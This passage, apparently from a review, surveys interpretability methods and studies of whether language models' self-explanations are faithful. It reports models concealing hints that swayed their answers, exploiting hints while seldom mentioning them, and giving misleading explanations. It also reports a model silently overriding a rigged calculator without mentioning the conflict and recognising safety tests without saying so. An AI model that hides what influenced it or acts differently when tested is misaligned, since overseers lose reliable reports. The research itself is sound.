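A complete record is therefore not an explanation, although it made an exact simulation possible. One difficulty for the methods was that a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. People who study neural networks can choose simpler tasks, but they have a different disadvantage. A small team designed the chip in modules, so it had a tidy description to find, whereas nobody knows how tidy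 the best description of a trained network would be.

### Splitting activity into features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

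Dictionary learning is an attempt to undo this. A program learns a large collection of "features", each a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and describes the activity at any moment as a sum of a few of them. (These features are inside the network, unlike the inputs that "feature attribution" refers to.) Suppose that two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and that the dictionary contains the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Then

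(3, 4) = 3·A + 4·B = 5·C

Both descriptions are exact, but the program chooses 5·C because it uses one feature instead of two. This preference for few active features is called sparsity. It is a reasonable assumption because any one passage involves only a few of the things a model has learned about. However, the arithmetic alone doesn't show that the network treats C as a unit.

A sparse autoencoder learns features that rebuild a layer's activations. A transcoder, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, instead imitates what part of a layer does to its input, so it can stand in for that part. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which features at one layer can contribute to all later ones. It replaces the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of the network that process each token separately. For layer ℓ,

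a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ)·x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ)·a(k), summed over the layers k up to and including ℓ

Here x is the activity entering the layer, a is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the reconstruction of the MLP's real output y. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training finds the encoder E and the decoder D by minimising

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh( c·‖Dᵢ‖·aᵢ )

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second is the sparsity penalty over all features i, where Dᵢ contains the feature's output patterns. The function tanh is 0 for an inactive feature and close to 1 for a strongly active one, so the penalty roughly counts active features. In the two-neuron example with c = 1, the penalty is about 2 for A and B together and about 1 for C. The researchers choose c and λ, and a larger λ gives shorter descriptions with larger errors.

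For Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

### Putting features into words

A new feature has no name, so *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the 40 passages in which a feature was most active and asked it to describe the feature. The paper then tested the description on 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature. In "detection", the language model used the description to decide which passages activated the feature. In "fuzzing", it judged whether highlighted words activated the feature. Labelling and testing 540 features cost about $50.

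A vague label can score highly on these tests. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports scores of 0.84 and 0.76 for the label "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". The feature it describes was active on words such as "said", "statement" and "in", and the label would fit almost any newspaper article.

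Labels based only on the passages where a feature is most active can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that was active on "Michael Jordan" but more active on the word "synergy". Someone who read only the most active passages could easily miss the basketball player. Two newer projects therefore write labels from passages at all levels of activity. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a label lets a language model predict how active the feature is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder cases in which a similar feature is active but the labelled one isn't.

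Another check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature responds. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identifies eight features with label scores above 0.9 that didn't respond to any such text, although the way the passages began may explain three of these cases. A label can therefore fit the examples it came from and still not reliably predict how the feature responds to new text.

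### Tracing features to an output

An attribution graph shows how features led to one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and replace each MLP's output with the sum of its active features, plus an "error" term for whatever the features miss. The total now matches the original exactly.
2. They hold the attention patterns fixed. Attention is the part of the network that moves information from one token to another.
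3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature s on each later feature t as A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t), where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the direct paths between them. With everything else fixed, these effects simply add up to the total input of t.
4. They remove the parts that hardly affect the output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95% of the connections' effect.
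5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

In one example, the small research model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for writing D, A and G in the right positions, and these activate features for writing "DAG". When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has separate paths for the approximate total and the last digit.

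The last step takes the most human work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping, but Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

### Intervening on the model

The graph describes a substitute for the network, and the substitute could reach the same output by different steps. To check, researchers change features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "Digital" features, the features for writing "DA" weakened, as predicted. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" features strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less. This fits a graph in which the two groups contribute along parallel paths.

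These experiments are more informative than disabling a transistor and seeing whether a game starts, because the graph specifies in advance what should and should not change. They also test the labels, since suppressing a feature labelled "say DAG" should make "DAG" less likely, regardless of which passages the label was based on.

Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. But one layer after a change, its effects in the complete substitute model already differed noticeably from those in the original, and the differences grew with each layer. The interventions also kept attention fixed, so they can't reveal mistakes that come from ignoring how attention changes.

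### What the features leave out

No single percentage measures how much of a model's behaviour the features explain. Ameisen and colleagues report several:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs, 18-layer research model | 11.5% |
| The same error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Prompts on which the research model's most likely next token stays the same when features replace all its MLPs, without error terms | 50% |
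| Share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error terms, in one representative graph | 0.80 |
| Share of the influence on the output that goes back to the prompt and not to error terms, in the same graph | 0.61 |

The 50% is probably low for ordinary text, because the test excluded prompts on which the model was very confident. The test is also demanding, since one mistake at an early layer can spoil everything after it. But an error term is an unexplained part of the calculation, and it could contain the most important step. These results date from March 2025 and concern models that are now old. The larger of the two models was harder to reconstruct, even with three times as many features.

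The fixed attention patterns leave another gap in the graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", mainly to features on the tokens after option B. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is what most people would want explained. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

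The graphs are also hard to read. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, and a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. For one acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score (the measure that was 0.80 in the table) of 0.87. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 nodes reduced the score to 0.58. Smaller graphs are therefore easier to read but less complete, and each graph covers only one prompt.

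### Translating activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that features and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". The method it announces produces sentences instead. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model, the verbalizer, turns a list of activations h into a text z. A second, the reconstructor, turns z back into activations. Training minimises the average of

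‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Their autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. To make the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on Claude's guesses about what a language model would be attending to in a given passage.

The verbalizer's explanations helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In a separate test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of a half-finished rhyme, made matching edits throughout, and used the reconstructor to adjust the model's activations. The model's rhyme changed as intended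 about half the time.

There is also some evidence that descriptions of a model's activations contain information that the model can't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text.

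### Whether the sentences are true

The training rewards text that lets the reconstructor recover the activations, even if the text is false. If one person always writes "red" to mean blue and the reader has learned this, they will still understand each other. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that a sentence identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

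*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's descriptions are true. In one experiment, an autoencoder started training on deliberately false statements about each passage. After training, it recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal autoencoder, although 99.3% of its claims were still false or implausible. The experiment used one small model, and even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of its score.

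Normal autoencoders also produce many false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders released by Anthropic and found that the original passage contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. The explanations evidently preserve the gist but include invented details. Dingeto (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Replacing a specific claim with a false alternative detectably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims tested, though Dingeto calls this figure a lower bound because the test is insensitive.

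All these checks concern claims about the passage, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model had inferred or intended would be the most useful, but there is usually nothing to check them against. A verbalizer may also add its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier verbalizers often answered from their own knowledge when the model under study lacked the information. Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about activations, have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among them, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) points out that the answers come without any measure of confidence.

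Better training helps to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the passage by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) propose first recovering the source text from the activations and then having a separate model answer questions about it, so that people can inspect the recovered text. This should make errors easier to spot, but the recovered text still describes the model's input rather than how the model processed it.

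Interpretability tools can reveal what information is present in a network without revealing why the network produced its output. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Access to sparse features, activation oracles or a natural language autoencoder did not improve the agent's predictions. The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

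### Who can use these descriptions

Developers and specialist auditors can already use natural language autoencoders, because they can treat each description as a hypothesis and test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and claims that recur across several tokens more than isolated ones. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 received a wrong result, 492, from a rigged calculator and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's description suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph, which doesn't depend on these descriptions, supported this. Natural language autoencoders also helped auditing agents discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, a task on which sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

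A regulator would have more difficulty, since the sentences are easy to read but hard to verify. To look for discrimination, it would still do better to test the model's decisions directly. Internal evidence is more useful when behaviour alone could mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised some safety tests as tests without saying so, which affects how much its good behaviour in them proves. They consider their measure suitable for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer for such findings and the interventions that support them, but could repeat the work only with access to the model's activations. The tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) are for models whose weights are public.

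Loan officers and applicants can't yet rely on any of these descriptions. An attribution graph is far from the concise and intelligible explanation that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires. A verbalizer's sentences are intelligible, but a lender that copied them into a refusal letter would risk giving the applicant a false reason. The applicant would learn more from a counterfactual that the lender had checked by rerunning the model.

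## Explanations that language models give of themselves

The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Researchers at Anthropic traced the calculation with an attribution graph and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the total roughly. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, in which they add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

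The reply gives a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it misdescribes how the model found it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such examples and so developed its own method. The trace captures only part of the computation and can't rule out some carrying elsewhere in the network. Even so, the reply omitted the rough estimate that the trace found.

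### Three kinds of account

The reply about carrying the 1 is an explanation given after the answer. Language models also write a chain of thought before they answer, and they sometimes report internal states, as in "I'm uncertain". These three kinds of account need different tests because different things would make each of them true.

A model can draw on its chain of thought as it continues writing, so the text may be part of the process that leads to the answer. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and used that line to reach 95, it really would have carried the 1, although the text still wouldn't show how it had added 6 and 9. A reason given after the answer can't have helped to produce it, so it will be right only if the model retains some information about what did or guesses correctly. A report of an internal state is the hardest to check, because it need not correspond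 to anything in the model's other output. Researchers therefore have to change the state or the circumstances and see whether the report changes as it should.

A chain of thought can also be false. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers saw features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation that the researchers found no sign of in the trace of its internal computation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

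### The case for distrust

Anthropic's account of the addition example can be extended into an argument that self-explanations are unfaithful by default. Models learn to explain from explanations that people wrote, which describe how people think. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting human text, pleasing the people who rate its replies or reaching correct answers, but not for describing its own computation accurately. A plausible false explanation would earn the same reward as a true one, so a model would give a true one only by luck.

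The point about human explanations is largely right, but a model may also work in roughly the way people describe. Someone who explains a loan refusal usually mentions income and missed payments. A language model that learned about lending from human text may well rely on the same facts, in which case the human explanation would also be true of the model. Addition is an unfavourable example because the model's method is so unlike the textbook one.

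The point about rewards is fair for ordinary training, but training can produce abilities that nobody rewarded directly. The easiest solution for a network might be to use the same internal information both to give an answer and to explain it. Developers can also add the missing reward, as several research groups have done. The argument is a good reason to distrust untested self-explanations, but only experiments can show how often they are wrong.

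### Hints missing from the chain of thought

The usual test of whether a chain of thought is faithful adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't acknowledge the hint, the reasoning is unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of such tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models followed suggestions from a supposed expert without mentioning them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

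In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training that rewarded only the final outcome raised these rates modestly before the improvement levelled off. When such training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This supports the point that a model rewarded for reaching the expected answer gains nothing by disclosing how it got there.

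Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint in words changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Influence acknowledged |
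|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

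These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but they don't prove that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the developer may have updated the model. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of judge. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases, put acknowledgement of the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably in part because a chain of thought can mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

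Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests that use only misleading hints could therefore overstate how often models acknowledge correct ones.

Young also searched for keywords separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer. On average, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The answer format could also explain the gap, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a short answer naturally leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way,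 someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

A model can also easily use a short hint without writing about it, but it has to write out the steps of a long calculation that it can't do internally. Young mentions an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought may remain useful for detecting dangerous behaviour even if they don't mirror the computation perfectly. The hint experiments are compatible with this. They show that when a chain of thought doesn't mention a factor, this is weak evidence that the factor had no effect.

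### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests become less informative as models stop being swayed by hints. They instead measured how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions, which is the idea behind simulatability. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. They paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset, usually about a real person who differed in one or two facts, and tested 18 models on the resulting 7,000 pairs.

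Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the model's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the similar one, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or a third. This means wrong predictions fall by a third, counting any new mistakes the explanations cause.

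Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' errors. Some of the remaining errors are due to random variation, since nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a gain of 35.6%, and even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved only 77.8%.

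This is good evidence that self-explanations carry some information about how a model will behave. But the gain is an average and varied widely by subject: it was 42.8% on questions about diabetes and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved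 similarly on the same question.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign outside the dilemma that models mainly hide socially awkward reasons. When they changed facts about a person whose income the model had to predict, its explanations were more often misleading if the changed fact was education or occupation. Changing race, sex or age made no clear difference to how often they were misleading. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task. This is less sinister than concealment, but it misleads the person who receives the explanation just as much.

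### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An explanation can help an observer even if the model that wrote it has no special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested whether self-explanations draw on such knowledge by replacing each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If self-explanations were only plausible guesses, the replacements should have helped observers just as much.

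Models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in all five families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. The Gemma 3 family had the smallest advantage, 1.7 percentage points. Gemma 3 models write no separate chain of thought, so their advantage can't come from rereading one. Mayne and colleagues take the results as evidence that models have privileged access to information about their own decisions.

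In the same figures, explanations by outsiders achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain that self-explanations did, so little of the benefit depends on such access. Another capable model that had seen the question and the answer could have written most of what made the explanations useful. This fits the claim that models explain themselves much as people would explain the same decision. Such explanations can still be useful, because the ordinary explanation of a decision is often roughly right.

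*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), tests explanations that take the form of an edit. A model first classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review, and then had to change the text as little as possible to flip its own classification. The explanation counted as faithful if the classification flipped when the model classified the edited version. The study tested ten models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The rate of flips rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

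This test requires little self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would flip almost any classifier's label for a film review, so a model can pass by knowing about reviews rather than about itself. A flip also doesn't show that the edit was the smallest possible. When the researchers told a model to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked. However, the edits were less faithful as explanations, because they flipped the classification less often.

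Larger models seem to explain themselves better, up to a point. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, the smallest of which has 0.6 billion parameters, but there was no clear trend among the leading commercial models. A very small model may be unable to write a useful explanation at all. Once a model can write one, making the model larger doesn't reliably make the explanation more faithful.

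### Reports of internal states

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested models' reports of, loosely speaking, stress. Four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, had to submit data to a program that rejected every submission for a new reason. The models didn't know the task was impossible. With every action, they had to describe their state in a few words and rate its unpleasantness from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

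The models could also use a tool that, according to its description, cleared internal caches and returned the system to a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. A control tool with a neutral description had much less effect, and none on Claude Opus 4.5's average rating. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so the description was enough by itself to lower them.

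Szeider accepts that the reports may be unfaithful, following what the text implies a model should feel, or may faithfully describe an internal state that the text has changed. A person who takes a short break can also feel better without having made progress, so a lower rating after the reset isn't necessarily false. In another version, Szeider told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic, but the effect persisted in two of the four models. Under those instructions a lower rating was wrong, because no submission had succeeded. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on such ratings to tell whether an AI agent is making progress.

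To separate the two interpretations, researchers need to know the model's internal state, and one way to know it is to create it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this with a method called concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a comparison text, and treated the difference as the pattern for "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did and associated the thought with loudness or shouting.

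Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model doesn't infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model registers the state internally before putting it into words, and doesn't merely blurt out a word that the state has made more likely.

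The experiment satisfies the causal condition because the researcher controls the state. It also gives good evidence for the third condition, since the model reported an injected thought at the start of its reply, before the injection could have shown in the text. Lindsey concedes that the evidence for the fourth is indirect. Asking whether the model notices anything unusual helps, because "yes" isn't part of the injected concept.

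Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey injected it at a suitable layer and strength. Other models did so less often. Even in successful trials, the models added details, such as how the thought felt, that nobody could verify and they may have made up.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently drew on its earlier internal state and not just on whether the word suited the conversation. The experiment also shows that someone with access to the activations can make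 a model claim an intention it never had.

These results show that a model's reports can depend on its internal states even if developers haven't trained for it. But a success rate of 20% under favourable conditions doesn't justify believing an ordinary report, and Lindsey describes failure as the norm. The models tested are more than a year old, and Lindsey thinks the ability may grow as models improve, so newer models need their own tests.

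### Training models to disclose what influenced them

If unfaithful explanations persist because training doesn't penalise them, developers can try to penalise them. They can change an input, see whether the output changes, and reward explanations that correctly indicate the result. They need this indirect test because nobody has a full description of the model's computation to compare the explanations with.

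In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a language model questions with and without a cue, such as the user's own opinion. A second language model read the chain of thought from the version with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, making up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Hase and Potts then trained the first model to prefer the faithful versions to the unfaithful ones.

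On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model could detect 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model hadn't simply learned to report an influence on every answer. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt was far less effective.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the user adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model answered "no" on the grounds that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and would normally be judged unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It then answered "no" again. As Hase and Potts intended, the training made the model disclose that it was deferring to the user but did not make it defer less.

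The improvement carried over to cues not seen in training and to other sets of questions, but largely not to cues that argue against an answer. Hase and Potts scored detection by combining the share of influenced answers detected with the share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified as uninfluenced. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Training on general variations of a question, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, improved predictions by only about two percentage points. Training on either cues or these variations didn't help with the other.

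Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained the reasons that models give after answering. They inserted a word or a biased suggestion into a question. For example, one question states that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model concludes that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might conclude that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. The reward was

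r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is the case; otherwise r = 0

Cheah and colleagues measured success as the correlation between an insertion's influence on the model and whether the model mentioned it, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. This measure penalises a model for mentioning irrelevant insertions as well as for hiding important ones. For biased suggestions, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.664 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 in Qwen3-8B. On question sets not used in training, it reached up to 0.691.

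In another experiment, ordinary supervised training made the models fairly good at answering, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their decision. They still left the insertion out of their explanations, often giving generic reasons instead. A model can evidently learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it.

Transfer between kinds of influence was weak here too. After training only on random words, Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.178 on biased suggestions. Training on biased suggestions didn't help with random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no comparable transfer in either direction.

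### Explanations of a model that has changed

Cheah and colleagues point out a weakness in their method. They determined only once, before training, which insertions were influential, and training then changed the model. Some labels may therefore be out of date, and the researchers didn't measure how many. A model could in principle learn to describe accurately how it worked before training instead of how it works now.

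In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a certain cue were removed, using correct explanations of the original model's behaviour. A penalty discouraged the model from changing its behaviour during training, but some behaviour changed anyway. The researchers then tested cases where the correct explanation differed between the original and trained models. When the trained model's explanation matched one of the two, it usually matched the one for the new behaviour (79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals of requests), even though nothing in the training data had described that behaviour.

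Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old model better. Guo and colleagues suggest that if the labels stay close enough to the model's current behaviour, the model learns to explain by reusing the computation that produces its answers. To test this, they copied activations from one prompt into another at many points in the network. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it.

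This is the most direct evidence that training can connect an explanation to the computation behind an answer. It also weakens the argument from rewards, because the explanations came to follow the current model even though the reward favoured agreement with an earlier one. But the explanations answered only one form of question, about a cue the researchers had already picked out, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model has complete access to its internal computations.

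In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used interpretability methods to identify what a model's internal features responded to, then trained models to give the same descriptions when shown a feature's pattern of activity. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own features scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. On the same features, Qwen3-8B scored 70 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74 at best. The gap was wider on whole activations, which none of the models had trained on and which were scored on a different measure. There, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 50, Llama 3.1 70B 34 and Qwen3-8B 21.

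Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of the model under study, did about as well as the model itself. The advantage apparently came from having similar internal representations, even if they belonged to a different model. The descriptions also inherit any errors in the interpretability methods that supplied the training data, including labels that are too vague or too narrow.

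All this training depends on influences that researchers can insert or remove. For example, a lender could train a language model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, so that it discloses when sex affected a decision. But the lender could then find out whether sex mattered by comparing the two decisions. Faithful self-explanations would be most valuable for influences that nobody has thought to test, but developers can't yet rely on them for those influences because training on one kind of influence transfers only weakly to others.

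## How convincing explanations affect the people who rely on them

Requirements to explain AI systems usually assume that an explanation helps people notice mistakes, correct them and contest the result. The AI Act's rules on human oversight and American guidance on medical software both depend on this assumption. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning.

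For an explanation to improve a loan officer's decision, the officer has to read it, understand it, recognise when something is wrong with it, and make a different decision as a result. Experiments have found problems at each step.

### Reading and understanding

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system called Marvin and asked how they had used it. In a sample of the comments, 42% mentioned using Marvin's explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check its reasoning. Another 9% described using the explanations, which highlighted important words, to skim the text faster.

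Long explanations are harder to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found chains of thought repetitive and badly organised, and they lost track when the model corrected itself. Some had to search the web to verify a step.

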